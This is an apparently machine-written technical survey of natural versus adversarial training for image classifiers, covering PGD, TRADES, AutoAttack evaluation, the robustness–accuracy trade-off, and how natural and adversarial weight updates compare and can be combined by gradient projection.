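# Natural and adversarial training: what each can take from the other

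## Natural training, adversarial training and the routes between them

Natural training and adversarial training are two ways of fitting a neural network to labelled data. Natural training, also called standard or clean training, adjusts the network's weights so that it makes few errors on unmodified examples. Adversarial training adjusts them so that the network still makes few errors after an attacker has altered each example to do as much harm as possible within a small fixed limit. Researchers turned to adversarial training because a change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate, naturally trained image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence.

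Adversarial training usually takes several times as much computation as natural training, and the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. But both methods can start from the same data and architecture, which raises the question of whether adversarial training could benefit from natural training. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, especially on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck.

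### The two objectives

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Natural training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

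In each step of natural training, the program draws a batch of images, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way against that gradient.

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put a maximisation inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

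Here $\delta$ is a perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The size of that set is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest entry, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

An adversarial step has to deal with the inner maximum before it can touch the weights. No exact method exists for a deep network, so the program searches with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and then repeats

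$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The program now takes the gradient with respect to the image and keeps the weights fixed. The gradient's sign shows whether increasing or decreasing each colour value raises the loss. The program moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the budget. Take a colour value of 100 and a random start at 103. If the gradient stays positive and $\alpha$ is 2, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 108, the most the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10. After these steps, the program makes an ordinary weight step with the perturbed image as the training example.

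That last step needs justification because the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. For smooth functions, a classic result called Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid descent direction for the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, since their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the justification is partly empirical. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from 100,000 random starts around the same image ended at very similar loss values.

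*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step predecessor of PGD. The method makes the whole allowed change in a single step along the sign of the gradient. The paper also offers an explanation of why such small changes do so much damage. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$, each in its harmful direction, shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. An image has thousands of inputs, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift.

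### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image counts as robust whenever the attack fails, whether because no harmful perturbation exists or because the search missed it, so a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had 87.3% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

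PGD can give misleading results even with many steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to two weaknesses. The first is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result. The second is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image shrinks towards zero. In finite computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying the network's raw outputs by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of the network's decisions or making it more robust.

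Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of them with a loss that such rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten points. One model scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD alone and 0% under the full ensemble.

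Gradient-based attacks can also succeed where Square Attack mostly fails. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested defences for face-recognition networks, and one of them kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack but 0% once gradient-based attacks were included.

Smaller distortions still affect everyday comparisons between methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, in several ways. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, scored 53.61% under ten-step PGD, against 51.81% for the plain version. That lead of almost two points disappeared under AutoAttack, where MART scored 46.70% and the plain version 46.74%.

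AutoAttack is a minimum test and was introduced as one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on it, also records results from stronger attacks when available. A model that adds an operation called MeanSparse to an already robust network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation.

### The trade-off

Robustness and clean accuracy tend to conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case in which the conflict is unavoidable. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows this rule exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can shift an input by $\epsilon$ can always move it to where the label is different, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every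 input the same label has an error of 50%, with or without an attack.

Real images may not resemble this example, and other explanations of the trade-off focus on what networks learn from real images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites one that attributes the trade-off to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but stop doing so under attack.

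Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts: the natural error, and a boundary error that counts inputs the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a change of label. Their method TRADES, the usual way to weight the two goals, adds to the ordinary loss on clean inputs a penalty for the largest difference an attacker can create between the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. A weight $\beta$ on the penalty sets the balance, and in the common form that *SORA* (2026) gives, the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

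$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Raising $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

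The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the RobustBench table as of April 2026. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD (2017 method) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Highest-ranked model (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

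The highest-ranked model, which appears to nearly escape the trade-off, is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. More ordinary training runs still show the trade-off. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy with plain adversarial training, and a WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49% and 50.96%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with natural models of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average, and 7.92 points lower where the architecture matched exactly. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 for exact matches. The natural baselines come from published results with differing training recipes, so the decimals deserve little weight. The CIFAR-10 average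 also includes four models with robust accuracy below 2%, so it is a poor guide to how much clean accuracy is lost at any particular level of robustness.

A robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the highest-ranked model, fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People shown the attacked images in a small study also scored about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels.

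Below that ceiling, adversarial training may be giving up some clean accuracy unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues identified training images on which an attack could change the model's prediction with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, and weakened the perturbations on only those images. Clean accuracy improved and robustness hardly changed. If this result holds generally, natural training could restore some clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

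### Four routes

Help could pass between the two regimes through their updates, through starting weights, through a teacher's predictions or through shared weights.

An update is the change in the weights after a training step or an epoch (a full pass over the training data). The simplest way to combine updates is to combine losses. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in early work on adversarial training, weighting the clean and adversarial losses by one half each. On MNIST, this also helped on natural data, cutting one network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The error on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% with ordinary training to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. More selective methods use gradient projection, which keeps only the part of the natural update that agrees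 with the adversarial one.

Natural training can supply the starting weights for adversarial training. The published TRADES algorithm allows this because it can start from either random or pretrained weights. Once adversarial training begins, the clean objective from natural training is no longer used, so adversarial training can overwrite what the network learned earlier.

The robust network, the student, learns to match the outputs of a naturally trained teacher. Because the student copies outputs rather than weights, the two can have different architectures. In robust self-training, for instance, a naturally trained model labels extra unlabeled images, and the student learns to reproduce those labels on both the clean and perturbed versions (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020)).

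In the shared-weights route, two models or two branches of one model train side by side, one on clean images and the other on perturbed images, and share some of their weights. This route is not sharply separate from the update route, since any network trained on a mixed loss uses all its weights for both goals. A useful way to tell them apart is whether each regime also has some weights that the other doesn't use.

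MixedNUTS falls outside all four routes. It blends the outputs of a robust and a non-robust classifier when it labels an image, and needs no exchange between them during training. The RobustBench table lists it at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

The routes can succeed or fail independently. If natural and adversarial updates point in opposite directions, adding them together is a bad idea, but a naturally trained teacher might still give its student better targets than the labels alone do.

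### Three claims

"Natural training helps adversarial training" can mean that it saves computation, raises clean accuracy at equal robustness, or raises robustness. Evidence for one of these benefits is often weak evidence for the others.

The saving in computation is the easiest to establish. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of an image through the network. A natural iteration takes about 3, one for the forward pass and the equivalent of two for the backward pass. An adversarial iteration with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss takes about 27, nine times as many. The PGD steps take 20, the clean predictions that guide them take 1, and computing the loss and its gradient takes 6. If natural iterations could replace half of the adversarial ones, the average would drop from 27 to 15, a saving of 44%.

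The saving depends on what natural training replaces. By the same count, each iteration of adversarial training with a one-step attack and the ordinary loss takes about as much computation as 5 forward passes, so replacing half of the iterations with natural ones would save only a fifth. Using a network that someone else pretrained also makes the total computation look smaller than it was. The count doesn't show whether the schedule with less computation produces an equally good network.

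A gain in clean accuracy is evidence of what natural training contributes only if robust accuracy stays level, because lowering $\beta$ in TRADES can by itself raise clean accuracy by nearly ten points. RobustBench has a suggestive comparison between two WideResNet-34-10 models. TRADES has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, while Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training, which uses a naturally trained teacher, has 88.22% and 52.86%. The second model is 3.3 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.2 points lower in robust accuracy. Different teams trained the two models, so the teacher may not account for the whole gain, and the comparison shows no sign of added robustness.

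A method has to beat well-tuned adversarial training on robust accuracy, with the same network, data, budget and attack, to show that natural training raises robustness itself. Including more clean examples does not reliably achieve this. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks on a random mixture of budgets and doubled the weight on unperturbed images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose for both networks tested, but accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85% for a ResNet-18 and fell from 48.27% to 46.63% for a WideResNet-28-10.

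The effect of extra data can also be mistaken for a benefit of natural training. When a natural teacher labels additional images, the student gains both a teacher and more images, and only a control with the same images can separate their effects. Many reported gains are also small. Wang and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points under AutoAttack across three runs of the same method on a ResNet-18, so a half-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of an improvement.

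## Comparing the two update directions

Natural training can contribute weight updates to adversarial training only if those updates move the weights in a useful direction. Researchers usually compare the natural update $u_n$ with the adversarial update $u_a$, both made from the same starting weights, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u_n,u_a)=\frac{u_n\cdot u_a}{\|u_n\|\,\|u_a\|}$$

The cosine between the two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For a linear classifier, both updates have exact formulas, which show how natural and adversarial training can push the weights on strong features in the same direction and those on weak features in different directions. For deep networks, the calculation is only approximate and can be very inaccurate.

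### Batches, epochs and layers

The shortest update is a single step on one batch. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method that recombines gradients during adversarial training, computes a clean gradient on a batch of images and an adversarial gradient on PGD-perturbed copies of them, both at the same weights. It treats the perturbations as constants when differentiating, as Danskin's theorem permits for smooth losses. In plain gradient descent, an update is the negative gradient times the learning rate, so the cosine between the two updates equals the cosine between the two gradients.

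Jiang and Singh (2024) compare updates over a whole epoch in *RAMP*, a training framework for robustness to several kinds of perturbation at once. From the same starting weights, they run one epoch of natural training and, separately, one epoch of adversarial training, then subtract the starting weights from each result. With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 391 steps, and the two runs have different weights after the first step. Each epoch's update therefore includes all the effects that accumulate during the epoch, such as momentum, while a batch gradient is computed at a single set of weights. The cosine between the natural and adversarial batch gradients does not predict the cosine between the epoch updates, or the reverse.

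It also matters whether the cosine covers the whole network or one layer. The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the layers' cosines, and the weights depend on how large each layer's updates are:

$$\cos(u_n,u_a)=\sum_l \frac{\|u_n^l\|\,\|u_a^l\|}{\|u_n\|\,\|u_a\|}\,\cos(u_n^l,u_a^l)$$

Suppose the natural and adversarial updates both have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of 0.9 between them, and length 1 in another layer, with a cosine of −0.9. The overall cosine is 0.88, although the second layer's updates are nearly opposite. Jiang and Singh compute a separate cosine for every layer and use the natural update only in layers where the cosine is positive.

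To first order, a small natural step whose cosine with the adversarial step is $c$ lowers the adversarial loss by $c$ times as much as an adversarial step of the same length. The reduction is a tenth as large at a cosine of 0.1, and the loss doesn't change at a cosine of zero. The natural step raises the adversarial loss only when the cosine is negative, so a cosine near zero is not in itself a sign of conflict, though it is easy to misread as one.

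In high dimensions, a cosine close to zero can still be well above chance. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so chance alone gives cosines of around 0.0003. A measured cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular but more than thirty times the chance level. The cosine between two natural-training gradients from different batches is a fairer baseline, because real gradients come from the same network and the same labels and so aren't random directions.

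The adversarial direction may also be less steady than the natural one. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) assume that perturbing an input within the budget $\epsilon$ changes the clean loss's weight gradient by at most $K\epsilon$, for some constant $K$. They prove that, between two settings of the weights, the adversarial gradient changes by at most $2\epsilon K$ more than the clean gradient does. This upper bound allows for instability but doesn't prove it. However, when they nudged the weights of a freshly initialised network in a random direction, the adversarial gradient changed abruptly, while the clean gradient changed more smoothly. Some of the difference between natural and adversarial updates may therefore come from the adversarial update changing direction within a few steps.

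Even a well-measured cosine leaves out the lengths of the updates. Ye and colleagues also caution that angles between gradients don't directly measure how a step changes the network's margin under attack.

### The linear classifier, worked exactly

Take a classifier with weights $w$ that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The margin $m=y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The worst perturbation moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction, so $\delta=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$. It lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where the $L^1$ norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the attacked loss is

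$$\log\big(1+e^{\epsilon\|w\|_1-m}\big)$$

The best direction for each feature here depends only on the label and the sign of the feature's weight, so no search is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their one-step method is exact in this case. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% by changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

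Differentiating the two losses with respect to $w$ gives the updates, at a learning rate of 1:

$$u_n=\sigma(-m)\;y\,x$$

$$u_a=\sigma(\epsilon\|w\|_1-m)\;\big(y\,x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\big)$$

The factor $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for examples that are harder to classify. On a single example, it affects only the length of the step. The natural step is in the direction of $y\,x$, and the adversarial step is in the direction of $y\,x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$. A positive weight therefore increases in the natural step whenever its feature points towards the correct label, but in the adversarial step only if the feature does so by more than $\epsilon$.

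For a numerical case, let $x=(1,\,0.1)$, $w=(1,\,1)$, $y=1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. The first feature is strong and the second is weak. The natural direction is $(1,\,0.1)$ and the adversarial direction is $(0.8,\,-0.1)$, so

$$\cos=\frac{0.8-0.01}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{0.65}}\approx 0.98$$

The natural step raises the weak feature's weight and the adversarial step lowers it, but the two directions are only about 13 degrees apart. The strong feature adds 0.8 to their dot product and the weak one subtracts only 0.01, so the opposite changes to the weak feature's weight have little effect on the angle.

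Images have many weak features, and their contributions add up. The next table repeats the calculation with more copies of the weak feature, each with value 0.1 and weight 1.

| Weak features | Cosine between the updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | −0.85 |

The individual features stay the same from row to row, and the two regimes always agree on the strong feature and disagree on all the weak ones. The overall cosine can therefore be high even when the regimes disagree on every weak feature, or negative even when they agree on the feature that matters most. To find out which features they agree on, one has to compare the parts of the update separately. Splitting the update by layer helps only if strong and weak features affect different layers.

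The row with 100 weak features also shows how much the lengths of the steps can matter. The clean margin is 11 and the attacked margin is −9.2, so the classifier is confidently right on the clean input and confidently wrong on the attacked one. The natural step is about 0.00002 long and the adversarial step about 1.3. With natural training, the classifier has almost stopped learning from this example, so adding the natural update without rescaling it would change almost nothing, whatever the cosine.

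The two update directions can also differ because of batching. The batch gradient averages over examples, and the factor $\sigma$ weights each one by its difficulty. An example can be easy when clean and hard when attacked, so the batch directions in the two regimes may come mainly from different images, even if the directions match for each individual image.

The subtraction of $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ resembles $L^1$ weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. But adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside the loss. Once the margin comfortably exceeds $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the factor $\sigma$ becomes small and the pull fades, whereas weight decay pulls just as hard however large the margin is. Goodfellow and colleagues found this difference large in practice. A multi-layer network on MNIST trained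 well on adversarial examples with $\epsilon=0.25$, but weight decay on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left training error stuck above 5%.

### Weak features on average

The worked example uses one input, chosen to make the point. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove a version for the average over a whole data distribution in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the expected change in a one-layer classifier's weights after a single adversarial training step on a randomly drawn example.

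The theorem has three assumptions. The loss must be a non-decreasing convex function $g$ of $-y\,w\cdot x$, which covers the logistic loss and the hinge loss. Each feature must be centred so that its averages in the two classes are $a_i$ and $-a_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's strength and equals the average of $y\,x_i$. The group $S$ of features that the theorem applies to must be independent of all other features given the label.

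If all the weights in the group are zero, the expected step moves each of them in proportion to its $a_i$, which is the correct direction. Otherwise the theorem bounds the group's average change:

$$\bar\Delta_S\;\le\;\overline{g'}\,(a_S-\epsilon)$$

Here $\bar\Delta_S$ is the expected growth of the weights away from zero, averaged over the group with larger weights counting for more. The strength $a_S$ is the same kind of average and is negative if the weights mostly have the wrong sign. The factor $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss at the attacked examples, which tends to be large early in training and small near the end. If $a_S$ is below $\epsilon$ and this slope is positive, the right-hand side is negative, so the weights shrink on average. They shrink faster the further $a_S$ is below $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the bound for natural training, which is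 positive for any group whose weights have the right signs, however weak the features are.

The proof uses the fact that the classifier tends to have a larger margin on examples where a feature points strongly to the correct label, and a convex loss is less steep at larger margins. The examples that would raise the feature's weight most therefore count least in the update, so the average change can't exceed the feature's average agreement with the label times the average steepness of the loss. The other features don't affect this relation because the feature is independent of them.

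In the worked example, where the strengths are 1 and 0.1 and the budget is 0.2, the upper bound is 0.8 times the slope for the strong feature and −0.1 times the slope for the weak one. The negative bound is enough to prove that the weak feature's weight shrinks, but the positive bound doesn't by itself prove that the strong feature's weight grows. The theorem also shows that the bound becomes exact as the group's weights approach zero, so small weights on strong features do grow.

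The independence assumption is the most restrictive one for images. Neighbouring pixels are correlated even among pictures of the same class, so a single pixel rarely qualifies as a group. All the features together always qualify, because there are no other features for them to depend on, but the theorem then describes only the overall average, and some weak weights could still grow while others shrink. The result also covers only one expected step, not the weights at the end of training. A version for more than two classes needs a further technical condition on the data.

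Chalasani and colleagues looked for the predicted shrinkage in logistic regressions on two datasets. Mushroom describes about 8,100 mushrooms by 22 categorical features, and the task is to tell edible ones from the rest. Spambase describes 4,601 emails by 57 numbers, and the task is to detect spam. They trained each model both naturally and adversarially, using the exact perturbation with $\epsilon=0.1$ for adversarial training. They then used integrated gradients, which divides a model's output among its inputs, to measure how unevenly the features contribute to each prediction. In a one-layer model, a feature's share is proportional to its weight times its distance from a baseline value, so weights near zero give shares near zero. They summarised the shares by the Gini index, which is 0 when all features contribute equally and close to 1 when a single feature contributes everything.

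Adversarial training raised the sparsity index by 0.06 on Mushroom and 0.17 on Spambase, while accuracy on clean data fell by 2.5% and 0.9%. Several features that clearly influenced the natural Mushroom model had essentially no influence on the adversarial one. The theorem predicts this direction, but it describes single steps and the experiment measured finished models, so the results support it only indirectly. Natural training with an $L^1$ penalty raised the index almost as much, by 0.06 and 0.15, which fits the algebra. Accuracy fell by 2.6% and 0.1%, so on Spambase this method reached nearly the same sparsity with a smaller loss of accuracy.

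Adversarial training did not resemble an $L^1$ penalty in deep networks. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised the index by 0.081, compared with 0.022 for the $L^1$ penalty, and lost less accuracy. A deep network has no single weight for each input feature, so the effect of adversarial training on weak features there can't be simple shrinkage of individual weights.

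*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an upper bound on the distance between the weights of naturally and adversarially trained linear models. The bound grows with $\epsilon$, the square root of the number of features and the number of epochs. It is loose, because it stays positive at $\epsilon=0$, where the two procedures are identical and the distance should be zero.

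### Deep networks to first order

In a deep network the worst perturbation has no exact formula, but for a small enough budget the loss is nearly linear in the input, and the linear argument goes through with $\nabla_x L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, in the role of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

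*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) stated this expansion for a family of norms. Training against an attacker limited in one norm adds a penalty on the input gradient, measured in the dual norm. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $L^1$, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used the expansion to show that, for small budgets, training on an even mixture of clean and attacked examples amounts to natural training with a penalty of weight $\epsilon/2$ on the size of the input gradient.

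Differentiating the expansion with respect to the weights gives the relation between the two updates:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta L+\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

The adversarial gradient is roughly the clean gradient plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient of a penalty on input sensitivity. When the budget $\epsilon$ is very small, the clean part dominates and the cosine is close to 1, unless the clean gradient has itself almost vanished. As the budget grows, the penalty has more influence, and the cosine falls if the penalty's gradient points the other way. Dong and colleagues assume that the two gradients on an example differ by at most $K\epsilon$, which bounds the angle between them without relying on this approximation. If $K\epsilon$ is half the length of the clean gradient, the angle is at most 30 degrees and the cosine is at least 0.87. $K$ is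 hard to know for a real network, so the bound is more useful for explaining the cosine than for predicting it.

If the expansion were accurate, natural training with the penalty should give nearly the same robustness as adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms could dominate for any realistic budget, but in their experiments the first-order term was larger, and the penalty helped even against iterative attacks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) gives a more demanding test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Penalising the input gradient on clean images alone gave 51.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 92% of the 56.12% from adversarial training. Applying the penalty at attacked images slightly improved on adversarial training.

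So the first-order term accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves. The updates may still differ substantially at each step, since two training runs can reach similar robustness by different paths.

### Where the expansion fails

The expansion can be inaccurate even for the linear classifier, because the logistic loss is curved. In the example with one weak feature, the clean loss is 0.287 and the true attacked loss is 0.403, which the expansion estimates as 0.387, an error of 4%. The relative error is larger for the weak feature's update. The true adversarial step is $(0.265,\,-0.033)$ and the first-order step is $(0.275,\,-0.017)$, so the expansion gives the correct sign for the weak feature but only about half the shrinkage.

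With 100 weak features, the expansion fails, predicting an attacked loss of 0.00035 when the true loss is 9.2. It also gets the sign of the update wrong for every weak feature, so it would raise weights that the true adversarial step lowers. At a clean margin of 11, the loss is almost flat, so its input gradient is tiny and shrinks further as the margin grows. A network can therefore lower a gradient penalty by becoming more confident on clean images, without becoming more robust. The same vanishing gradient makes PGD tests unreliable under the cross-entropy loss, and here it distorts the training signal.

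In deep networks, the network's curvature adds to the error of the linear approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that this error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length. They measure local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. An alignment of 1 means the loss is linear across the region, so a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation. When alignment is near zero, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the rest of the region.

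In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 using one-step adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255. For about 23 epochs, the linear approximation stayed accurate, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under the one-step attack. Then accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0%, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and local linearity dropped sharply. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Perturbation size clearly affects it. With training stopped early, reducing the attack's step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under PGD from 36.35% to 45.35%.

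Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the same failure every 100 batches. Within one such interval, the cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and ten-step PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. These are directions in the space of images, not weight updates, but the change affected the updates directly because the one-step attack no longer did any harm and the network was in effect training on clean data. Its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

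In such a network, the cosine between natural and "adversarial" updates could be high simply because the attack had stopped working. Comparisons of the two updates therefore need a multi-step attack with more than a few weak steps. During the collapse Pan measured, robust accuracy under a three-step version of PGD was as high as 86%.

Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The one-step training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. A natural update perpendicular to a one-step adversarial gradient could therefore also destroy most of a network's robustness, even though its cosine of zero with that gradient suggests it is harmless.

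## Adding the agreeing part of the natural update: gradient projection

Jiang and Singh add natural updates to adversarial training only in the layers where the natural and adversarial updates point in a similar direction. They call this part of RAMP adversarial training with gradient projection, or AT-GP. In their experiments it slightly raised both clean and robust accuracy and added little training time. They also give a theorem to explain why it should help. But the method also shortens the adversarial step, which might account for much of the gain.

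### One epoch of the method

In each epoch, the program trains two copies of the network from the same weights $\theta$, one naturally and one adversarially, to get the updates $u_n$ and $u_a$.

The program then goes through the network layer by layer and computes the cosine $c_l$ between the two updates in layer $l$. If the cosine is zero or negative, it discards that layer's natural update. Otherwise it multiplies the natural update by the cosine, so a layer with a cosine of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its natural update and a layer with a cosine of 0.1 keeps a tenth. Finally it mixes what is left with the adversarial update:

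$$\theta^l_{\text{new}}=\theta^l+(1-\beta)\,u_a^l+\beta\,\max(c_l,0)\,u_n^l$$

Jiang and Singh set the mixing weight $\beta$ to 0.5. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in TRADES. The next epoch starts from the new weights, and the program discards both copies.

Two layers with two weights each are enough to show what the rule does:

| | Natural update | Adversarial update | Cosine | Natural part kept | New step |
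|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1.41, 0) | (1.21, 0.5) |
| Layer 2 | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | −0.32 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In layer 1, the new step is the average of (1.41, 0) and (1, 1), so the natural update turns the step towards the first weight. In layer 2, the updates conflict, so the program discards the natural one and averages the adversarial one with zero, which halves it. If the updates conflicted in every layer, the method would be adversarial training with each epoch's update halved.

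The adversarial step usually shrinks in agreeing layers too. As a fraction of the plain adversarial step, the distance that the new step covers in the adversarial direction is

$$(1-\beta)+\beta\,c_l^2\,\frac{\|u_n^l\|}{\|u_a^l\|}$$

For layer 1 this is 0.85. For two updates of equal length with a cosine of 0.3, it is about 0.55. In that case, the natural update would have to be eleven times as long as the adversarial one to make up the difference.

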